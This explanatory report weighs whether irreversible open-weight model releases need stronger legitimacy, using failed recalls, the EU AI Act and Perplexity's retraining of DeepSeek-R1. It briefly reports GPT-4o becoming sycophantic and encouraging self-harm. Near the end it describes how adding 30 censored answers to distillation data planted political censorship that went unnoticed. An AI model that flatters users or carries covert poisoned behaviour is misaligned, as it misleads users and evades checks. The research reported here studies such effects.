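# Do irreversible AI model releases need stronger legitimacy for the values they carry?

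## What is the argument that irreversible releases need stronger legitimacy?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by running a user's words through a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model behaves. Developers set the weights through training, in which they show the program a vast number of examples and adjust the numbers until the output comes closer to what they want. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

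Some people argue that because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, a developer should need more public input, more caution or broader agreement before doing so than a company needs before adopting a rule it can easily change. A model's values here are its trained tendencies about what to refuse, recommend, favour or treat as contested, and the term does not imply that a model holds convictions.

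### How values enter a model, and who can change them afterwards

A model acquires values at several points in its training. In pre-training, it learns patterns from a large body of text, and the choice of text influences its values. For example, a collection heavy in one country's newspapers will make that country's customs look normal. Developers then refine the model's behaviour in post-training. One widespread method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and further training rewards the kind they preferred. Another is constitutional AI, which trains the model to follow a list of principles written in ordinary language.

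Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that scholars often mistake these methods for answers to which values a model should have. The methods only carry values into the weights, after someone has chosen the raters and their instructions or drafted the principles. Two of their examples are a shopping assistant that will not buy meat and a writing tool that will not put an email into gender-sensitive language. In both cases, the user has to live with someone else's decision. Ratings also make the decision harder to see. According to *Position* (2026), which criticizes training models on pooled human preferences, a model "aligned to aggregate preference" reflects whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. The developer's decisions about these tendencies before release are the initial value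 choices.

What happens to those choices later depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw it. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the science for governments, that a host can roll out a fix to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anybody adopt an update. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, adds that such a developer cannot withdraw access or moderate use. Users can retrain the model to add a language or culture missing from the original data, or to remove its safeguards. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol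 that no single party controls.

Many users like that open releases are irreversible. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of people who run open models and discuss them on the forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that they value protection from silent updates that alter a system's behaviour. As they see it, a provider that can correct a hosted model can also change its values without asking.

### A moderation rule for comparison

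Social media platforms also write value choices into their rules. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, rewrote the "hate speech" section of its guidelines and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) logged the changes in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks platforms' terms. The new text allowed users to allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, and it dropped the statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. Fortune (2025) reported that Holocaust denial and Blackface remained prohibited. In a post that Tech Policy Press reproduced, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the rules had become too restrictive and that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress.

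The procedure drew as much criticism as the content. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision* that the change had surprised Meta's Oversight Board, a 21-member body that rules on users' appeals against the company's moderation. In April 2025, the Board wrote in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that it was concerned that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and had published nothing about any prior human rights review. It asked Meta to assess the effects on LGBTQIA+ people, immigrants and Global Majority countries, and to update the Board every six months.

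That is poor procedure by most standards, but the complaint could still lead Meta to change the policy. Meta can rewrite it at any time for all its users at once, so a review after the fact is worth requesting. If Meta had instead published a model trained on the same view of what counts as hateful, a critical review could shape the next model, but Meta could not apply the findings to the copies already in circulation.

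The comparison is imperfect because reversing a moderation decision may not undo its effects. In the same batch of decisions, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's choice to leave up three posts from the British riots of summer 2024 that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims. The Board ruled that the posts were likely to incite further unrest, but it did so months after the riots. If any reader had acted on a post in the meantime, deleting it would not have undone the harm.

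### Revisable rules and reversible consequences

How easily people can change a rule is separate from how easily they can undo its effects. Andrae's German dissertation on democratic theory, *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017), calls a rule or decision revisable if people can formally change it later, and reversible if they can undo its consequences. On his account, revisability is neither necessary nor sufficient for reversibility. A parliament may repeal a law, for example, and find that the law's effects remain.

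Andrae also distinguishes two degrees of irreversibility. Under strict irreversibility, some options are gone for good. His standard example is nuclear power, because a society that gives it up must still store the waste for ten thousand years. The second degree, which he calls factual and this report calls practical irreversibility, covers consequences that people could undo only at prohibitive cost. His examples include currency reforms and the transition from a planned to a market economy. He considers costs prohibitive only when they deter a whole society from an alternative it would prefer. He therefore does not count the Palace of the Republic, a landmark of the former East Germany, as irreversible, although Berlin spent more than 100 million euros on dismantling it. He also does not require a reversal to restore the past exactly, as long as the outcome has equal value.

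A developer can revise its decision to publish an AI model by deleting the file from its website and announcing that it no longer supports the model. Copies that people have downloaded remain, so the decision is revisable, but its main consequence may be irreversible, strictly or practically. Because Andrae allows for equivalent outcomes, reversing a release would not have to mean destroying every copy. It might be enough for almost everyone to move to a corrected successor, though whether they do is an empirical question.

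### What legitimacy adds to safety and correctness

A decision is legitimate when people who disagree with it still have reason to accept the decider's right to make it. A defeated candidate may think the voters chose badly but has reason to accept their right to choose, because the count was fair. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Democratising AI*, where they write that democratic processes need not produce agreement on the best decision, and should aim for acceptance that the process was fair and well-considered. But people can accept a process out of ignorance or because of good publicity, so legitimacy should depend on whether they have good reason to accept it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which proposes combining people's values through a jury and a voting rule, warns that if designers choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule without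 enough openness, an appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative results.

Safety, unlike legitimacy, concerns how likely a model is to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. A model could pass every safety test on weapons and cyberattacks and still present one side of the abortion debate as settled fact. Its critics could then ask who had the right to settle the debate.

Legitimacy is also different from correctness. Majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, as *Position* points out, so a fair process can produce a bad rule. An unfair process can also produce a good one. If three founders of a company decided over lunch how their model would discuss euthanasia, they might reach the wisest answer available, but people who disagreed with it would have been given no reason to think those three were entitled to decide.

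### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People disagree about which values a model should have, and nobody can settle the disagreement by proof.
2. People who lose a contested decision have more reason to accept it if they can reopen it later.
3. A choice that people can reopen is also worth more to them while they are still learning about its effects.
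4. Publishing a model's weights removes the possibility of reopening the initial value choices.
5. A developer who removes that possibility must put something in its place.

Therefore, before publishing weights, a developer needs something more than it would need for a choice it could later revise.

The claim that publication closes the matter (premise 4) is factual and has two parts. The first is that nobody can retrieve the copies, which Bengio and colleagues and NTIA both affirm. The second is that the values in those copies stay as they were, which is far less certain, because anyone who can download a model can also retrain it. After publication, the developer can no longer revise the copies other people hold, but each holder can revise their own. Whether this makes the original choice final or leaves it more open to change than before is one of the main points in dispute.

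Premise 3, the claim about learning, rests on option value, the extra value of a choice that leaves later choices open while more information comes in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, quantifies this concern. Its baseline applies a one-time penalty to open-weight policies because nobody can recall copied parameters. The size of the penalty is an assumption, so the model ranks release policies for a given view of the worst outcomes but cannot show which view is right. It also applies a penalty for delay when a developer gives defenders access first. Premise 3 alone does not settle whether the loss from irreversibility is larger than the loss from waiting.

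The claim about losers (premise 2) comes from democratic theory. Andrae takes it from the theory of majority rule, where a minority can accept defeat because it may become the majority and change the law. Jascha Amery's legal study, which is built on the same pair of terms, likewise treats the changeability of a statute as an element of its legitimacy. But AI companies are very different from parliaments. No one outside Meta could vote its policy down, and only the provider, not the users, can change a hosted model's values. A hosted model therefore has the advantage described in premise 2 only to the extent that regulators, customers or public criticism can influence the provider. If none of them can, hosted and published models are much closer in legitimacy than the argument implies.

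Disagreement (premise 1) is easy to observe, and Steingrüber and Baum explain why it matters. If someone could demonstrate which values are correct, that would justify building them into a model. Nobody can, which leaves what they call a justificatory gap, and democratic procedures offer a political justification instead of a theoretical one. They also raise the objection that a model's values coerce people only when those people cannot easily go elsewhere. A shopper who finds only vegan food in one supermarket, for example, can walk to another. This objection is strong where users pick their own open-weight model from among many, but weaker for a patient whose clinic has built its booking system on one and who may not know which.

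The argument depends most on premise 5, which gets the least attention. Even if a revisable decision is more legitimate than an irreversible one, extra effort beforehand may not make up the difference. Someone might instead conclude that developers should not publish weights at all, or that the benefits of openness justify a somewhat less legitimate decision. Extra effort may also fail to compensate the right people. Andrae's worry about irreversible decisions is largely about later generations, who had no part in them, and consulting more people today does not give them a say.

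### Input, precaution and consensus

The argument concludes only that a developer needs "something more", and advocates differ on what that is. One proposal is more public input, which concerns who takes part. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) comes close to this proposal when it argues that the decision to open-source a model is itself consequential, and that influence over it can and likely should pass from private laboratories to others. How much legitimacy public input confers depends on its form. Seger and colleagues rate open consultations low because the participants select themselves. They prefer assemblies of people drawn by lot to mirror the population, who hear from experts before they decide.

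More precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a version of this for open weights, a tiered system in which a model's openness depends on demonstrated safety and on the risks of its context. A developer could meet these requirements without consulting any outsiders. The evidence it gathered would be about danger, and would do little to settle whether a model should treat euthanasia as an open question.

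Wider consensus means that more people must agree, for instance two thirds of an assembly where a simple majority would normally do. Steingrüber and Baum argue that the values everyone affected can agree on may be too minimal to govern a model's behaviour, and that anyone who adds further values to fill the gaps is again imposing contested ones.

Precaution, public input and consensus are separate demands, and a developer that has met one has not necessarily met the others. A citizens' assembly might vote by 51 to 49 to publish an untested model tomorrow, which would involve a great deal of public input but hardly any precaution or consensus. A cautious company might test for two years and consult nobody. Precaution mainly addresses the claim about learning (premise 3), since time and testing help only if they yield information that could change the decision. Input and consensus address the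 claims about disagreement and about losers (premises 1 and 2). Critics who ask for "more legitimacy" should therefore say which of the three is missing.

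## What can and cannot be undone after a model's weights are published?

The claim that publishing a model's weights makes the initial choice of values final depends first on whether anyone can recall the copies. NTIA wrote that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed", and Bengio and colleagues also think the copies cannot be recalled. Every holder could in principle delete the file, but no developer could realistically find and persuade them all.

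Developers have nonetheless withdrawn weights after other people had copied them, and they have withdrawn hosted models too.

### Three failed recalls

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that on Friday 3 March someone posted a download link to the forum 4chan. Copies soon spread over BitTorrent, and one person filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the torrent link. According to VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

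Meta then turned to copyright law. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, announced that Meta had requested the removal of one user's copy and cautioned others against uploading the weights. On 20 March an agent for Meta sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) against the llama-dl project. The agent alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed, so GitHub processed the notice against the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice could not stop the torrents, because torrents have no central host that could comply.

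The LLaMA leak shows that sharing weights with a restricted group can be as hard to undo as publishing them. It is limited evidence about values, because Meta had not decided to publish the weights and nobody was objecting to how it had trained the model to treat contested subjects.

WizardLM-2 is more relevant to the argument because its developers withdrew it over a missed check on the model's behaviour. Microsoft researchers published the model on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. The WizardLM team apologized on Hugging Face for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or offensive output that all new models had to pass, and promised to publish the model again once the test was complete.

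By then Microsoft could no longer withdraw the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, was already offering it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and published toxicity test results for it.

Microsoft also had a weaker legal position than Meta because its team had announced two of the three WizardLM-2 models under Apache 2.0, a licence that irrevocably permits anyone to copy and redistribute the work.

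The third model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, generates images from text. Runway ML, a company in New York, published it in 2022 and removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford researchers had found links to suspected child sexual abuse images in LAION, the dataset used to train the model, and had identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted developers to withdraw such "tainted models" from distribution. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. If so, the company may never have hoped to get the copies back, and the removal failed only if judged by Thiel's aim of ending the model's distribution.

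Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion v1.5 certainly failed by that standard. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archival copy on the same site, and its hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, matches the original's. In *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, flishh labels another mirror as a copy of Runway's deleted page, and that mirror was still online in August 2026.

The copies were also popular. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Among models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025, "stable-diffusion-v1-5" ranked second with 2.4 per cent of downloads, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" ranked fifth with 1.1 per cent. Both are almost certainly re-uploads, since the model dates from 2022. Together they had more downloads than the top entry, DeepSeek-R1, which had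 2.8 per cent.

The download figures probably overstate how many people were using the model. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody meaningfully uses, so they count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. Re-uploading a model restarts that year, so their count can still include automatic downloads of an old model at a new address.

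### Recalls of hosted models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that external evaluation had identified encouragement of self-harm as well as this flattery. The paper contrasts the episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. OpenAI could not have rolled that model back, and people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

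A provider can also switch a model off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time and so disabled both models for all customers. The recall was complete, but it also took the models away from Americans, whom the directive did not cover, and one government and one company made the decision.

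When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model's style and others because they had come to treat it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Users protested again when the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although OpenAI said only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day.

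This case complicates the idea that reversible choices are easier on people who disagree with them. The users were objecting to the reversal itself, the withdrawal of GPT-4o, and they could have kept the model if its weights had been open. Their protest did work for a time, as contesting a decision afterwards is supposed to, but it helped only paying customers. The power to recall a model helps people who want it changed or gone, but it works against people who have come to rely on it.

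Researchers also lose something when a vendor retires a model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, a 2026 count of language models in the biomedical literature, includes a tally of papers that appeared after the vendor had retired the model they used. Nobody can rerun such a study on the same model. Open-weight models have no such retirement date, and 133 of the papers counted had used Meta's Llama 2, which dates from July 2023.

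### Four things a recall might undo

Undoing a release can mean deleting existing copies, making copies harder to get, replacing the model as the default in products, or reversing the effects it has already caused. Developers have much more control over some of these than others.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies other people have made. WizardLM-2 was online for only a few hours, but that was long enough for people to copy it. The provider of a hosted model can delete every copy, unless the weights have been stolen or shared. LLaMA's weights were supposed to stay within an approved group, but they spread beyond it after one member of the public posted a link.

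Hosts can partly undo easy access to a published model by removing it. Bengio and colleagues consider such removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, and Casper and colleagues agree that ending service can make a model much less accessible. But hosts decide case by case. When Runway first published Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, saying it was a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Hugging Face flagged the page and waited for a formal request, and Stability AI then withdrew its takedown request, according to the thread *Report : Legal issue(s)* on the site.

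When one host bans a model, users can also upload it to another. Users moved more than 5,000 models that recreate real people's likenesses to Hugging Face after the sharing site Civitai banned them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

A recall of the very largest open models might be more effective than the three recalls above, though none of those cases tests this. Half of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues recorded in 2025 were of models with no more than about 406 million weights, which run on an ordinary computer. Far fewer people can run a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and the companies that offer it as a service are easier to find and pressure. For a hosted model, the provider can close access in a day.

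A product's default model is the one it runs unless someone changes it. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 changed the default for every user. Deleting an open-weight model doesn't do that, though it does disrupt some products. After Runway removed its page, software that looked up settings there stopped working unless the user had saved a copy. A developer posting as dn6 explained the problem on 30 August and pointed people to other addresses for the same model. The deletion therefore forced some product makers to act, but the easiest repair left them with the same model and the same values.

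Developers cannot undo the effects a model has already caused, whether they host it or publish its weights. Rolling back the flattering version of GPT-4o did not undo the actions of anyone who had already followed its bad advice, and images made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 still exist after the model's page is removed. A host can limit exposure, however, and in the GPT-4o case limited it to a few days. Whether ordinary use also changes people's values permanently is a separate question that applies to both kinds of model.

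These differences matter because safety and legitimacy depend on different parts of a release. If the worry is that a criminal will use a model to write malicious software, one surviving copy is enough, so the failure of the three recalls is decisive. The objection about contested values depends much more on widespread use, which people can change. A copy of an old model on an archivist's disk affects nobody's view of euthanasia, but a model that a thousand clinics use by default might. The strongest evidence of irreversibility is about copies, so it supports the objection about values less than it supports the worry about safety.

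### Does obsolescence work as a slow recall?

If nearly everyone abandons a model within a year or two, its publisher may not need to recall it. On Andrae's account, a release could count as reversed if users generally moved to a corrected successor, so it matters how long people keep using old open models.

The best evidence that models quickly become obsolete comes from their use in science. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of a model rises after release, peaks and then declines. The peak came about four years after release for models from 2019, and a year and a half after release for models from 2023. Each later release year is associated with a 23 per cent shorter lifespan, and release year predicts lifespan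 better than whether the weights are open.

She defines a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stays above half of its peak. If 1,000 papers use a model in its best year and 450 do so three years later, its lifespan is over, but 450 papers that year still rely on it. She also has to leave out models whose use is still rising, because their peak isn't known yet. That could make recent models look shorter-lived than they will turn out to be, although she reports that the result holds when she includes only models above a minimum age.

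Users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, move on much faster. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that, among accounts that first tried a model between January 2024 and January 2026, 5.4 per cent of those who tried a closed model were still using it in the twelfth week, against 4.8 per cent for open-weight models. These users leave open models about as readily as closed ones, even though nobody can force them to. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and Longpre and colleagues consider its users too limited a group to represent open-model use in general. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the same service, also describes some early adopters who keep using a model long term because it happened to fit their needs.

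*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose sharply at first and flattened after several weeks, and suggests that more advanced models caused the flattening. People may still be using the copies they have after new downloads slow.

Old models seem to last in software products. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that build in pre-trained models in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*. Developers changed a model in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about one in seven, and changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. They also tended to add new models beside the old ones rather than replace them. Many of the models in such projects do narrow jobs such as sorting text, where contested values may matter little, so the finding does not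 transfer directly to chatbots.

Companies that offer open-weight models as a service run older and newer versions side by side. This does not prove that customers are slow to switch to newer versions, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, a 2026 study of these services, because showing that would require data on the same customers over time.

On this evidence, use of an obsolete model falls quickly among researchers and people who choose their own model, but slowly where someone has built the model into a product. Users of such products have the least chance to object to the model's values.

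Obsolescence also has a weakness that better data would not remove. People move to a newer model because it is cheaper or more capable, and the newer model may contain the same disputed choice. If critics object that a model treats one country's family customs as normal, and its successors learn from much the same text, the objection will still apply after the old model falls out of use. Obsolescence helps the critics only if the developer, or a competitor whose model people adopt, has made a different choice.

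### The European Union's recall power

Governments can order a recall that a developer does not want. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, the European Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and can turn any commitments the provider offers into binding ones. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the original Act's timetable, these powers apply from 2 August 2026.

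The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and the definitions suit products with known customers. Withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. The provider of a hosted model could do both for European users by closing their access.

A request could achieve much less once weights are published. The provider could delete its own download page, stop running the model for customers and ask the business users it knows of to switch to another model. That would make copies somewhat harder to get and might change the default in some commercial products, but it would not bring back copies already downloaded. Article 93 requests also go to the model's provider, so a volunteer who keeps a mirror online, or a clinic that runs its own copy, would not have to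 respond.

The grounds for a request are a further difficulty, because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's reach and to harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that systematically disadvantaged one ethnic group might qualify. Even a widely shared complaint that a model is too permissive or too strict about euthanasia almost certainly would not, unless the provider had also broken one of its duties under the Act. The Commission's power is therefore weakest when the weights are already public and the dispute is about values, which is the situation that most concerns critics of irreversible releases.

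## Are the values in a published model fixed if anyone can retrain it?

Defenders of open release can accept that nobody can recall a published model and still deny that releasing it requires stronger legitimacy, because anyone with a copy can retrain it. On their account, the developer proposes values rather than imposing them. Someone who finds the model too preachy about euthanasia, or too deferential to one government, can train it to behave differently, while a user of a hosted model with the same complaint has to ask the company to change it.

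If they are right, publication opens the question of a model's values, contrary to the claim that it closes the matter (premise 4). Much depends on whether retraining really replaces the developer's choices, and on who can do it.

### Spreading power over values

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) starts from a premise that critics of open release accept, that people increasingly get information through models, much as they do through social media platforms. Deciding what a model may do is therefore consequential, and whoever decides should consider the views of the people affected. The developer of a closed model decides alone. If the weights are open, the developer chooses the starting behaviour, but others who build on the model can choose differently, so no single view governs every use.

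Kapoor and colleagues and the critics thus both object to companies settling contested questions on their own. The critics want companies to follow a better procedure before deciding, while Kapoor and colleagues want more people to be able to decide. Emad Mostaque made the complaint more bluntly when explaining why his company, Stability AI, had open-sourced Stable Diffusion. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, he said that the company trusted the community, as opposed to leaving the technology to a centralized, unelected entity.

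Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a version of the argument based on ownership, calling open weights "the only way an AI can truly be the user's property". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic only lend out their models, under rules they can tighten. The post suggests that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could make the difference between people living as free yeomen and as corporate serfs.

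The ownership argument goes further than Kapoor and colleagues' argument. They want many people to take part in deciding how models behave, whereas an owner can decide alone. On the ownership view, a developer needs no more public approval for a model's values than a publisher needs for the opinions in a book, because the buyer can ignore them or write in the margins.

Comparing a published model to a book works best when the model's owner is also its only user. Suppose a housing association runs an open model to answer its tenants' questions about repairs and eviction. The association, which is their landlord, can retrain its copy, but the tenants cannot. For them, the model's values are as fixed as those of any hosted model.

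### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented attempt to replace a developer's value choices began with R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published its weights in January 2025. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people asked R1 about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, it sometimes refused, but far more often it skipped the reasoning and gave a set text favourable to the Chinese government. When asked for the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China. This behaviour was in the weights, so it persisted when people ran R1 on their own computers.

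Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 in its products. According to eWeek, it said it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". In February 2025, Perplexity published a retrained version called R1 1776.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes how Perplexity's team identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored and built a system to detect censorship in several languages. The team used it to collect 40,000 user prompts that had set off censored replies. They then needed accurate, well-reasoned answers to train on. Perplexity described getting these as one of the biggest challenges and did not disclose its exact sources.

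Perplexity tested the new version on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade each question or give a sanitized reply. According to the model's page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the new version dealt with the sensitive subjects and matched the original on maths and reasoning. Perplexity chose the subjects, wrote the test and marked it, so independent checks matter.

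Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that models from OpenAI and Meta did not treat as unsafe. R1 1776, a version of R1 that Perplexity retrained, censored none of them. This is strong evidence that outsiders can remove a political restriction that a developer has trained into a model.

The same team found that the new answers were not always better. They got R1 itself to answer the prompts it normally censored, then asked two OpenAI models whether its answers or R1 1776's were more accurate. GPT-4.1 preferred R1's answer in 58 per cent of comparisons and o3 in 62.5 per cent. On the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin, GPT-4.1 faulted R1 1776 for describing him as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. AI judges also make mistakes, and the margins are moderate. Still, a model that no longer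 refuses a question may answer it wrongly, and a user who trusts it because it is "uncensored" may be less likely to check.

Another test found that the censorship returned in a compressed copy of the model. People often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision to save memory. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared compressed and full-precision copies of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and the full-precision copy refused none. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy gave R1's standard refusal, while the full-precision copy described the protests and the crackdown.

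A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had tested the full-precision model during development but served customers the compressed version. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Nobody at Perplexity had decided to restore the censorship. Most likely, retraining had suppressed the original tendency without erasing it, and rounding the model's weights brought it back.

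BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports on a developer known as xlr8harder, who gave models 50 requests on subjects such as the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. R1 1776 refused many of them when he phrased them in Chinese. He suspected a failure of generalization, in which behaviour a model has learned in one setting does not carry over to another. He also found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less willing to answer in Chinese than in English, so DeepSeek's choices may not fully explain the difference between the two languages.

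Perplexity therefore removed most of DeepSeek's censorship for people who used the full model in English. What remained affected people who used a compressed copy or wrote in Chinese, and this kind of censorship concerns Chinese speakers most.

### What derivative models inherit

Perplexity set out to change a political value, but someone who retrains a model to summarize medical notes probably never checks its answers about Taiwan. For models retrained for unrelated purposes like this, the question is which of the original developer's choices remain when nobody is trying to remove them.

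The starting values are measurable. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The underlying rates are less dramatic. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, on one set of questions DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in 5 per cent of English answers and 12 per cent of Chinese ones. CAISI also has a stake in the comparison, since its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary on the dangers of relying on foreign AI.

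In December 2025 CAISI reported a similar split by language in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. A developer who tested it only in English before building a product could easily miss most of the problem.

American models have political limits as well. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticize governments that restrict political speech. In *Model Audit*, a 2026 test that used the same prompts in Chinese and English, Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of them and DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro refused 22.5 per cent. Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political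 alignment* cites a study in which Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of 145 politically sensitive questions and Western models refused at most 3 per cent. Where refusal rates are similar, the open model has an advantage because its users can retrain it, while Gemini's users have to wait for Google to make changes.

A few families of models supply most of the derivatives. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that 63 per cent of the new derivative models published on Hugging Face in September 2025 descended from Chinese models. They also cite CAISI's finding that derivatives of Alibaba's models outnumbered those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 151,448 derivatives by 2026, 2.6 times Meta's total. These figures count uploads, many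 of which may have hardly any users, and Meinhardt and colleagues caution that no single source shows how far open models have spread. But if derivatives keep even a fraction of the original values, a handful of companies have influenced a very large number of products.

The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more weights, goes further, claiming that products built on Chinese models "necessarily inherit those biases". It offers no test of such products, and R1 1776 is a counterexample. The evidence on ordinary derivatives is mixed.

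In distillation, developers train one model on the output of another. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, starting from versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues ran a fixed list of 10,030 English prompts through all six and found censorship in no more than 0.3 per cent of replies. Rager and colleagues searched for topics that a model refused in at least half of several attempts. They found that the largest of the six, which has 70 billion weights, refused a range of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that Llama itself would discuss. These results suggest that little of R1's censorship reached the smaller models in ordinary English use, though some of it may appear under a more persistent search.

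Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily distillation could transmit censorship. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples in maths and coding, trained a small Qwen model on the mixture, and tested it on 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30 added examples, the model censored its answers to 191 of the 200 questions. Its scores on maths and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship. The censorship also spread to sensitive topics that the added examples had not covered.

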